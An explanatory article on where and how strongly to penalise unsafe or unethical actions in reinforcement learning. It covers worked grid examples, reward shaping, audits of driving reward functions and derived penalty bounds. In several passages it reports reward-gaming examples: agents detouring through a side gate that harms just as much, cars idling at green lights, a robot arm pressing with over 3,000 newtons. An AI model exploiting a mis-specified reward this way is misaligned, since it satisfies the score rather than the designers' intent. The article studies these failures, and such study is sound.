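# Where and how strongly to penalise: punishment in safe and ethical reinforcement learning

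## How penalties change what an agent learns, and the two choices they require

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it learns to choose the actions that bring in more reward in the long run. Researchers have trained game players, robot controllers and chatbots this way. Somebody has to write the reward, and a reward for finishing a job usually leaves out most of what people care about in how the job is done. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed, for example, gets no reward for going round a flower bed.

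One common fix is a penalty, a negative number that the designer adds to the reward when the agent does something unsafe or unethical. The designer must choose the penalty's placement, meaning which actions trigger it and in which situations, and its magnitude relative to the rewards for the task. Both choices matter because a penalty that is too small has no effect, and one in the wrong place can teach the agent to do the same harm in another way.

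### An agent and a garden

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a garden. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for arriving. The path around the garden takes 8 steps. The path across takes 4: one along the pavement to the front gate, one onto the first flower bed, one onto the second, and one out to the goal. The designer wants the agent to keep off the flower beds. Researchers call this a norm, meaning a rule about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted that the agent is able to break. They call each breach a violation.

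The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, the cells the agent can stand on), a set of actions (steps in each direction), a table of probabilities for where each action leads, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state-action pair (a state together with an action the agent can take there). In the garden, every step goes where the agent aims it, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1, but a gusty wind would make some of them fall in between.

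In a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Some norms fit this restriction badly because they concern the past. For example, a reward function can enforce "whoever tramples a flower must replant it" only if the state includes a record of the trampling. Murphy (2024) remarks in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, that rewards will in general have to depend on more than the latest step.

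A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to goal, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during it. Walking across the garden gives a return of 10 − 4 = 6, and walking around it gives 10 − 8 = 2. An agent that maximises return therefore crosses the garden. It is working as designed, because the reward function has terms for steps and the goal but none for the flowers.

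Most algorithms give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. A γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the task never ends, and it gives the agent an incentive to reach its goal sooner. But discounting also makes the agent short-sighted. If γ is 0.95 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, the agent's horizon is about 2 seconds, and a crash ten seconds away counts for about 0.6 per cent of its nominal penalty. A task of known length can do without discounting, and in the garden γ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

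The agent does not begin with a map. Many algorithms have it learn a Q-value, written Q(s, a), for each state-action pair: the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Under the best policy, the Q-value of setting off towards the front gate is 6. The Q-value of taking one step along the path around the garden is 4 and not 2, because an agent that follows the best policy from there turns back and crosses after all, which makes 6 steps in total. The agent picks the action with the larger value. In the algorithm known as Q-learning, the agent corrects its estimates after every step, moving Q(s, a) a little way towards

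r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward it has just received plus the best value it currently expects from the next state s′. A penalty enters as part of r. It first lowers the value of the step onto the flower bed, and on later visits the lower value spreads back to the steps that lead there. An agent of this kind has to tread on the flowers, probably many times, before it learns to avoid them. In a simulator that does no harm.

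### How large a penalty, and where

Now let the designer subtract points for stepping onto a flower bed.

| Penalty | Return for crossing | Return for going around | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | Cross |
| 3 on one bed | 3 | 2 | Cross |
| 4 on one bed | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 5 on one bed | 1 | 2 | Go around |
| 3 on each of two beds | 0 | 2 | Go around |

A single penalty changes the agent's route only if it exceeds 4, the difference between the two original returns. A penalty of 3 on one bed makes the crossing less rewarding but doesn't change the agent's behaviour. A penalty of 3 on each of two beds does, because the penalties add up to 6. The agent's choice depends on the total along each route, so nobody can judge the magnitude of a penalty without knowing its placement.

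The threshold of 4 depends on the penalty per step and the extra length of the detour, not on how much the flowers matter. Doubling the step penalty raises the threshold to 8, while lengthening the detour from 8 steps to 20 instead raises it to 16. Without discounting, raising the goal reward from 10 to 1,000 leaves the threshold unchanged because both routes reach the goal. Discounting also changes the threshold. With γ at 0.9, the two returns become about 3.85 and −0.91, a gap of 4.76. The penalty for the first flower bed arrives on the second step, so it is multiplied by 0.9. The designer would therefore need a penalty of about 5.3, and the 5 that was enough before is too small. For the same reasons, a −5 copied from a published environment may not suit a new one.

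A penalty can also fail because it is attached to the wrong thing. Suppose the garden has a side gate, on a 6-step path that crosses the same two flower beds, and the penalty applies only to the step through the front gate. The front path now returns 6 minus the penalty, the side path 4, and the path around 2. Any penalty above 2, whether 3 or 1,000, moves the agent to the side path, which takes longer and tramples just as many flowers. Attaching the penalty to the flower beds instead, whichever gate the agent uses, fixes this. At 3 points per bed, the front path returns 0 and the side path −2, so going around is best again.

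The gap is easy to spot with two gates, but not with thousands of states, many of which the designer has never looked at.

### Changes to the reward that leave the best policy alone

Some additions to the reward, however large, make no difference to what the agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which ones. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless, which is why only the ratio between penalty and task reward matters. The less obvious case is potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for every move from s to s′ the amount

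F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof is short, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out as a telescoping sum. Add up the shaping terms over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T, discounting as usual. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁). The second move subtracts Φ(s₁), and because it comes one step later the discount turns that into γΦ(s₁). The two cancel, and so does every later pair. What remains is

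γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero in the state where the episode ends, the first term vanishes, leaving −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Each optimal Q-value Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state cannot change which action has the highest value.

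If the potential is −3 on both flower beds and 0 everywhere else, the agent loses 3 points on entering the first bed, neither gains nor loses by moving to the second, and gets 3 points back on leaving. Crossing still returns 6, and would do so even if the 3 were a million, so the penalty has no effect on the best route. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers the same intuition and uses it to explain the condition on final states. If the episode ended on a flower bed, say because a gardener caught the agent there, the agent would not get the 3 points back, and they would become a real penalty.

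Designers use shaping to speed up learning by hinting at which states are promising, but careless hints can teach the wrong behaviour. If an agent gets 3 points for each step towards the goal and no extra penalty for a step away, it gains a net point every time it steps back and forth, so it can keep gaining points without ever reaching the goal. Shaping with potentials prevents this because, as Bahrpeyma notes, no policy can raise its shaped return by looping. For Q-learning with a plain table of values, this sort of shaping amounts to giving the agent different initial guesses. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents to use external tools, rewards a tool call by how much it improves the correctness of a trial answer. It cites the 1999 theorem on shaping with potentials only to justify the form of this reward, because its training procedure doesn't meet the theorem's exact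 conditions.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of addition may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. That is a warning for someone who shapes rewards to speed up a task, but it is also what makes penalties useful. The garden's designer wants the agent to give up the route that is best for the task, so later rewards must not offset the penalty. If a scheme penalises the agent for entering a danger zone and rewards it by the same amount for leaving, the two cancel out, discounting aside. But the theorem gives no guarantee about the policy that results from a penalty outside the protected class, so the designer has to find some other way of checking that the new best route is the intended one.

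### From norms to numbers

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) follows earlier work on ethical learning environments in separating two tasks. Reward specification translates norms into scores by defining what counts as a violation and assigning it a number. Ethical embedding combines those scores with the task reward so that the agent learns to avoid violations. In the garden, the specification might be −1 for each step onto a flower bed, and the embedding would then be a multiplier on that penalty. Crossing touches two beds, so the multiplier must exceed 2. If the specification counted only the first bed, the multiplier would have to exceed 4.

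Neufeld treats both questions, when to punish and how much, as matters of specification. The garden example suggests that the second is at least as much a matter of embedding, because whether a penalty is large enough depends on the task reward it has to outweigh.

On the first question, where to penalise, Neufeld looked over work on ethical reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2021 and found "limited discussion as to how or why the rewards are assigned where they are". This finding comes from a short review of related work and dates from 2022, so it is probably better to ask why each method assigns rewards where it does than to treat the finding as a verdict on the field.

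For a rule such as "do not drive above 50 km/h", a paper can leave out how it chose what to punish with little harm, because the choice is obvious. Neufeld contrasts this with the rules for a red light, where a driver must not proceed but may turn right if it is safe. To place a penalty here, someone has to decide that turning right counts as proceeding, since otherwise the permission would not be an exception. They also have to decide what counts as safe; Neufeld suggests that coming within a metre of another object might count as unsafe. Each decision changes which state-action pairs are punished. If a paper only lists those pairs, a reader has no way to extend the list to an unfamiliar junction, let alone to another country's traffic law. Neufeld proposes using a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from written rules, to determine which actions to punish.

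### Keeping the task and the norms apart

So far every consideration has gone into a single number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the signals separate, with one reward function for the task and one or more for violations, each with its own Q-values. Every policy therefore has several returns. At −1 per flower bed, crossing by the front gate scores 6 on the task and −2 on the norm, crossing by the side gate scores 4 and −2, and going around scores 2 and 0. The side gate can be ruled out because the front gate is better on the task and no worse on the norm. Of the other two, the front gate is better on the task and going around is better on the norm. Policies that can't be ruled out this way make up the Pareto front, and to choose among them the designer has to decide how the objectives relate.

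Under scalarisation, the agent maximises a weighted sum of its task return plus w times its violation return. Crossing is then worth 6 − 2w and going around is worth 2, so the agent goes around once w exceeds 2. Neufeld relies on an earlier theorem about such weights. If some policy keeps violations to the minimum from every starting point, there is a finite w that makes the agent choose, among the policies with the best violation score, the one that does best at the task. Researchers still have to find that weight. They can calculate it for a small environment that they know completely, but the result holds only for that environment. If the detour in the garden took 20 steps, for example, w would have to exceed 8.

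Under lexicographic ordering, the designer ranks the objectives, and the agent compares actions on violations first and considers the task only to break ties. Going around the flowers is then the right choice whether it takes 8 steps or 10,000. Doubling the penalty makes no difference, so the designer has to get the right behaviour through placement alone. Neufeld's version includes a threshold, and the agent treats all violation scores at or above it as equally good. A threshold of 0 gives the strict ordering. With a threshold of −2, walking over both flower beds would count as no worse than avoiding them. The strict ordering can keep the agent from doing its task. If the wind blew the agent onto the flowers once in every million walks around the garden, and never while it waited on the doorstep, the agent would wait on the doorstep.

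### Penalising and blocking

A designer who already knows which actions are forbidden can use a filter instead of a penalty. A filter is a separate program that checks the agent's options at each moment and removes the forbidden ones, so that the agent picks from whatever remains. Like a penalty, a filter needs a placement, but it needs no magnitude. It also gives a firmer guarantee, to the extent that the placement is right. Sometimes every available action breaks some norm, and then the filter needs a fallback. The one that Neufeld works with scores the actions by how much of the rule set they violate and allows the one that violates least.

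A filter does not plan ahead. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car on a road that runs through private property. If a filter stops the car at the boundary, the car has to turn back and look for another way, when it could have taken a lawful route from the start. The same thing happens at the garden. An agent that learned its route without any penalty walks one step to the front gate, is blocked, walks one step back and then takes the 8 steps around. It takes 10 steps in total and earns a return of 0, whereas an agent that had learned from penalties would have gone around at once and earned 2. This happens because the filter is added after the learning is over, and an agent that trained with the filter in place could have learned the detour as well.

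An agent that has learned from penalties to avoid violations can still commit one. In Neufeld's tests on a small version of the video game Pac-Man, agents trained with penalties still broke the norm occasionally. Adding a filter to an agent trained without penalties stopped the violations, but the agent won far fewer games. The agents that won most often had trained with penalties and then played with the filter on.

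## Driving simulators: crash penalties set by hand

In the garden, the designer could work out the return of every route and see how large the penalty had to be, but nobody can do that for a simulated city. Researchers who train driving agents usually pick a crash penalty, train the agent, watch it drive, and change the penalty if they dislike what they see. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the results of this trial and error.

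They reviewed 19 publications from 2017 to 2020. These were all the papers on reinforcement learning for driving they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They picked ten "focus papers", which they say they chose arbitrarily, and wrote to those papers' authors for missing details. They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

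| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward steer behaviour in a way that could change the best policy? | 13 of 19 clearly steered behaviour, 2 more arguably |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 failed |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | The other 2 of those 9 failed |
| Can the agent exploit a loophole? | One mild case, none catastrophic |
| Does it leave out outcomes that matter? | No count |
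| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper describe the problem incompletely? | 9 of 10 |

Most of the 13 failures on the first check come from penalties in the wrong place. One reward function, for example, penalises every lane change, even one that takes the car away from an erratic driver. Eight of the 13 were focus papers, and none of the eight included a guarantee, such as the one for potential-based shaping, that the extra terms leave the best policy unchanged.

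For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car. They could make the comparison for nine focus papers, and seven of the reward functions ranked the crash higher. One was the reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress, and subtracts 0.00002 for a total wreck and another 2 for leaving the lane. On a 1-kilometre route, the car that crashes gets a return of about 501 and the parked car gets 0.

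### From a crash penalty to kilometres per crash

The two remaining reward functions do rank the parked car above the crash, so the question for them is how much risk of a crash they accept. Suppose an agent completes a fraction p of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest. Its average return is

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Driving and staying parked are equally good when this equals G(parked), which happens at

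p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

At this indifference point, the agent completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and it drives another half trip on the way to the crash. If a trip has length L, the distance per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L.

In 2018, Isele and four co-authors published one of the two reward functions, which is for a car crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every time step (a fifth of a second), loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assume that the crossing is about 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A car that never moves reaches the time limit after 20 seconds, or 100 steps.

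| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Parked | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

So p is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which gives about 5.06 completed crossings per crash. The distance per crash is then (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km, or about 0.11 km. Under this reward function, a car that crashes every 110 metres scores the same as one that stays parked, and a car that crashes less often scores higher.

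For comparison, Knox and colleagues took human crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). American drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2014 and 2015, or one every 112,000 km. Drivers in their fifties had 315, or one every 511,000 km. To estimate the rate for a drunk teenager, Knox and colleagues multiplied the teenage risk by 37, a factor from research on blood alcohol, which gives about one crash every 3,000 km. The strictest of the nine reward functions, the other one that passed the second check, breaks even at about 1 km per crash, so none of the nine requires the car to drive more safely than the drunk teenager.

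The comparison is rough because the human figures omit unreported crashes and average over all kinds of road, whereas Isele's car only crosses intersections. But these differences are too small to explain the gap between 110 metres and 3,000 km, a factor of about 27,000.

Running the calculation backwards gives the penalty needed for a chosen level of safety. To move the break-even point to 3,000 km with everything else unchanged, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 270,000. To match drivers in their fifties, it would have to be about 46 million. The break-even point also depends on details that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. At intersections with a blocked view, Isele's team allowed 60 seconds instead of 20. With only that change, staying parked returns −3 and the break-even distance falls to 47 metres, so with the penalty still at 10, driving breaks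 even at more than twice as many crashes per kilometre.

### Thirty people tune a reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how people tune reward functions. Of 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92 per cent had used trial and error for their latest reward function. The team then watched 30 people from four American research universities design one. The study calls these participants experts, but most were graduate students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so the term overstates the experience of some.

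The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was hungry at every step unless it had just eaten, it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the rewards for four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

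Only 47 per cent of participants chose numbers that made the intended behaviour optimal when food and water were in opposite corners. The usual mistake was to rate each situation by how good it seemed and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though the ranking looks sensible. An agent that walks to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and receiving −1 per step while it is both hungry and thirsty.

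The participants tried about four reward functions each. Twenty-two of them tried several and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a version that did clearly better under at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. This criterion is loose, because a participant may have kept the version that suited the algorithm they were using.

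Their computer experiments are cleaner evidence. They trained agents on 107 of the participants' reward functions with four algorithms. One function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, and the gap narrowed but did not close in 30 further runs. For most pairs of algorithms, the ranking of reward functions under one was almost unrelated to the ranking under the other. Rankings also changed within one algorithm when the team lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8. The rank correlation across 5,196 reward functions was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. These results come from a single toy task, but they are a reason to doubt that a crash penalty tuned with one algorithm will suit another.

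### Why the choice stays ad hoc

A crash penalty both expresses how bad a crash is and guides an agent that at first crashes constantly. With a penalty of 270,000, an untrained agent would learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept this and suggest fixing the true penalty as part of the task but starting the training with a smaller one, which rises to the true value as the driving improves. Designers who use one number for both purposes lower it until the car moves and raise it until the car stops crashing, so the result depends as much on the algorithm and the length of training as on how bad a crash is.

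Readers then see only the final number. Only one of the ten focus papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. More recent papers also use round numbers. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) use nearly identical formulas and the same penalty of 10 for an accident. The second paper refers readers to an earlier study for the reasoning. In *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025), the crash reward is "usually designed as a large negative number, like -3000". *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) gives 50 points for regaining grip and −50 for a crash or a spin. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives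 the same −5 to any 3.2-second stretch in which the car collides with something or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area.

A crash penalty means little without the other rewards in the same function. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) subtracts 50 for a collision and adds 100 for arriving, so on those two numbers alone, one arrival offsets two collisions. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) adds 25 for success and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so three successes offset hitting five pedestrians. The penalty for leaving the road is also 15, so the final reward gives the car no reason to swerve off the road to avoid a pedestrian. Both reward functions include other terms, such as progress, that would change these ratios. These two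 papers are individual examples, not an audit. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use CARLA, but its aim is to classify methods and reward designs.

A designer can easily avoid choosing where and how strongly to penalise by turning a benchmark's score into the reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained agents in CARLA and in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. The nuPlan score is zero after a collision that is the car's fault, and otherwise mostly a weighted average of progress, distance from danger, speed and comfort. It doesn't count running red lights or stop signs, so the team left out the penalties it used for them in CARLA. When the team also copied the benchmark's weights into the reward and doubled the training data, the nuPlan score rose from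 91.3 to 93.9. In early tests in CARLA, the same reward made the driving worse, because a car standing still receives the maximum score for speed, comfort and distance from danger. In nuPlan, the car can't begin by standing still because it starts at the speed of the recorded human driver.

### A driving reward designed after the audit

Jaeger and colleagues cite the audit, and they stopped adding terms together for their main reward. The agent earns 1 point for each percent of the route it completes. Lesser faults such as speeding multiply what it earns at that moment by a factor between 0 and 1. A crash ends the episode and deducts 1 point. This removes some loopholes. With an older reward made of added terms, agents sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because standing at the next red light earned full marks for correct speed. With comparable amounts of training, agents scored 38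 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark with the new reward and 34 with the older one. With 30 times the data and some other changes, an agent trained on the new reward scored 64 and hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as the published agent trained on the older reward.

The reward function would still fail the audit's second check, because crashing halfway returns about 49 and staying parked returns 0. The loss from a crash also depends on where it happens, falling from about 100 points near the start to little more than 1 in the last few metres. The team kept the extra penalty small so that it wouldn't discourage a beginner from driving at all. This is the same compromise that Knox and colleagues had criticised, although here the designers explain it.

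In robotics, language models now do much of the trial and error of reward design. They write a reward function, check the training results and revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robots and finds that later rounds mostly adjust the weights in the reward function. Of 30 design choices tested across nine tasks, only four clearly helped. High scores also didn't guarantee good behaviour. A robot arm that did well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

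### When hand tuning is enough

Tuning by hand is easier to defend if the car, the roads, the traffic and the algorithm never change. The designer can then count the trained agent's crashes directly, and it matters little that the reward would misjudge some drive that never takes place. Knox and colleagues say that one of the audited rewards, written for a racing video game, should not be held to the safety standards of real roads. They also accept trial and error when designers tune a separate shaping reward, and when watching the agent changes designers' minds about what they want. The reward with nuPlan's own weights suits someone who cares only about the nuPlan score. In the food-and-water task, 83 per cent of participants wrote a reward that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, compared with 47 per cent for opposite corners.

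The designer still has to test the agent that will be used. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers usually train for longer after settling on a reward, which gives the agent time to find behaviour that never appeared during tuning. Five of the 30 participants also got the reward wrong even in the easy layout.

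## Lava grids and obstacle courses: how large a penalty must be

The driving researchers mostly chose a crash penalty by watching what the trained car did. Others calculate the penalty, usually for much simpler problems, such as a robot crossing a grid in which some squares are lava. They start with a given list of unsafe states and look for a penalty large enough that the best policy avoids them.

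### A single decision

Suppose an agent chooses once between a permitted action and a forbidden one, and the designer knows only that the task value of each lies between −M and M. To guarantee that the agent prefers the permitted action, the penalty on the forbidden one must be greater than 2M. In the worst case the forbidden action is worth M and the permitted one −M, so a penalty of exactly 2M only makes them tie. Balogh (2026) proved this in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* as one case of a more general result about keeping an agent's choices within a permitted set.

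If task rewards have no upper limit, no finite penalty is enough, because some reward will always exceed it. Balogh's simulated agent can earn 3 points for bringing water to a thirsty person, or r points for carrying on with its own task. With a penalty of c for leaving the person thirsty, the agent neglects them whenever r exceeds 3 + c, which is 4 points for a penalty of 1 and 1,003 points for a penalty of 1,000. Multiplying the value of the harmful action by a fraction has the same weakness. In one setting, a one-off reward of 36 overcomes a factor of 0.5, and a reward of about 34 million overcomes a factor of one in a million. Balogh therefore removes forbidden actions from the agent's options, as a filter does.

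A designer who wants to rely on a penalty alone needs an upper limit on the task reward. A game might give at most 1 point per step, but a trading program whose reward is its profit has no obvious limit.

### Penalties that arrive late

Harm often comes after the decision that caused it. A car going too fast to stop for a pedestrian has not hit anyone yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is not itself unsafe but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. The designer has to list only the collisions, not the irrecoverable states that lead to them. The penalty calculation also needs a number H, such that a collision always follows within H steps once it has become unavoidable. For the car, stopping time limits how far ahead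 the agent has to look.

Let the reward per step lie between r_min and r_max, and let unsafe states be absorbing, which means that an agent that enters one stays there and loses C at every step from then on. At best, an unsafe action brings in r_max for H steps and −C for ever after. Its discounted return is at most

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe for ever, so its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

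C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, γᴴ is about 0.904, so the penalty C must exceed 1/0.904 − 1, or about 0.106 per step. Applied at every step for ever and discounted to the moment of failure, that penalty totals about 10.6 points, just enough to cancel the most that the agent can collect in the ten steps before it fails.

The required cost depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. For rewards between 0 and 1, it works out as follows.

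| Steps to failure (H) | C per step, γ = 0.99 | C per step, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 0.653 | 193 |
| 100 | 1.73 | about 37,600 |

The sign of the task rewards matters too. If they lie between −1 and 0 instead, the first entry rises from 0.106 to 1.106. The agent then loses points even while it stays safe, so the unsafe state has to be worse than those losses. A designer can reuse the formula in a new environment but must find the reward range and H again.

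Thomas and colleagues built the bound into a learning algorithm. It learns a model of how the robot moves, uses the model to simulate ten steps ahead, and recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots: a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. An episode ended when the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, when its head touched the ground. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright from the hopper, the ant and the humanoid so that the task reward would not already include a reward for safety. Over five runs, the algorithm matched or beat the returns of four other safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations.

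Their theorem does not fully cover these trained agents, because the proof assumes the algorithm evaluates each action by the worst of its model's predictions. The team used the average instead, probably because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

### Why a larger penalty does not change the best safe policy

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) ask when a penalty leads to the same behaviour as a strict ban. They assume that actions have deterministic outcomes, that rewards are bounded, and that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within T steps. The agent receives the penalty once, when it fails. Under these assumptions, there is a finite threshold above which any penalty makes the best policies avoid failure whenever they can and do the task as well as any safe policy could.

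From some states, failure is unavoidable. An agent in one of them receives the penalty within T steps whatever it does, so each extra point of penalty lowers the state's value by at least γᵀ. A large enough penalty lowers the value of every such state so far below that of the states where failure is still avoidable that entering one is never optimal. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the optimal behaviour, because a safe policy never receives the penalty and keeps the same return, while the return of an unsafe policy only falls. In the garden, the agent goes around the first flower bed whether the penalty there is 5, 500 or 5 million.

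Their formula for a sufficient penalty is

p* = [r_max(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_max − r_min)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

if the overall reward range stands in for some finer quantities. V_min is the return of the best safe policy from the worst state in which the agent can still avoid failure. For the numbers used above, with T = 10 and V_min = 0, p* is about 12.7, close to the 10.6 from the other derivation.

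The designer can rarely compute the smallest penalty that works. Doing so requires knowing exactly which states make failure unavoidable and how long failure can take. It also requires V_min, which comes from solving the safe version of the task, the very problem the penalty was meant to help solve. In general, p* is only an upper bound on the penalty needed.

Massiani and colleagues give one example in which the formula is exact. A robot drives on a shelf, and the task reward favours driving off: the robot loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling. Discounting reduces the weight of future rewards by about 63 per cent with each unit of time. If the fall lasts one unit, a penalty of 4.4 for hitting the ground is enough. If it lasts five, the penalty must be about 295. The designer can avoid the larger penalty by penalising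 the robot when it leaves the shelf instead of when it lands. Where one unsafe event leads to another, a smaller penalty is enough if it is applied to the earlier event.

The task reward also affects how large the penalty must be. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching a stable orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave it 1 point for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect those points while already on course to fail. When they subtracted points for high speed and for using the thruster, the penalty had to be 136, because the satellite could now lose points by flying safely.

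### When outcomes depend on chance

In this theory, a finite penalty produces perfect safety because the agent can avoid failure with certainty. A car in real traffic can only make a crash less likely, so the penalty determines how much extra journey time it will accept to reduce that risk. This is why a stricter safety standard required an ever larger crash penalty in the calculation based on the driving audit by Knox and colleagues.

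A penalty also can't reliably produce a chosen level of risk. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can either stay put and earn nothing or take a risky action that earns 1 point and leads to a penalty p on the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.1, taking the risky action with probability θ has a value proportional to θ(1 − 0.1p). Suppose the designer would accept the risky action up to 10 per cent of the time. The best policy always takes it if p is below 10 and never takes it if p is above 10. At exactly 10, every value of θ scores the same, so an agent that always fails scores as well as one that fails 10 per cent of the time. Constrained learning with an adaptive multiplier is a more natural tool for such limits.

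Thomas and colleagues sketch how to extend their bound to random outcomes. An action is acceptable if the agent can keep its later chance of failure below p, and unacceptable otherwise. They assume every unacceptable action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The formula for C then has qγᴴ − p in a denominator. With p = 0.01, q = 0.5 and the same rewards, discount and H as before, C must exceed about 1.24, nearly twelve times the earlier figure. As qγᴴ approaches p, the required C grows without limit, because a larger penalty also lowers the value of acceptable actions, which sometimes fail.

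Thomas and colleagues add that q can never be larger than p, but q is limited in this way only if some unacceptable action is right at the borderline. With that limit, the denominator is negative, and no positive C satisfies their condition when rewards are between 0 and 1. The extension therefore works when there is a clear gap between acceptable and unacceptable actions, but fails when risk varies smoothly.

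### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that minimises the chance of failure even when nothing can bring it to zero. They call the smallest one that does so for every task the Minmax penalty. It replaces the ordinary reward for entering an unsafe state, and the episode ends there. To bound it, they use two properties of the environment. The diameter D measures how long an episode can last: it is the largest expected number of steps to an end state, among policies that are certain to reach one. The controllability K measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety: it is the smallest difference in failure probability between policies that differ in it at all. The bound is

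penalty > (r_max − r_min) × D / K.

If one policy fails more often than another, their failure probabilities differ by at least K. The riskier policy's expected penalty is therefore larger by at least K times the size of the penalty, which is more than (r_max − r_min) × D. Roughly speaking, the task rewards in an episode can't offset a difference that large. If careful driving lowers the chance of failure by only 10 percentage points, K is at most 0.1, and the penalty must be at least ten times as large as it would be if K were 1.

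Their simplest example is a chain of four states: a start, an unsafe state, a middle state and a goal. Each move earns a reward of −1. When moves always succeed, the safe route takes two moves through the middle state and earns −2 in total. The agent can also step straight into the unsafe state, which ends the episode with only the penalty. Rewards lie between −1 and 0, D is 2 and K is 1, so the formula gives a threshold of −2. The agent does better by entering the unsafe state if the penalty is −1.9, and by going to the goal if it is −2.1.

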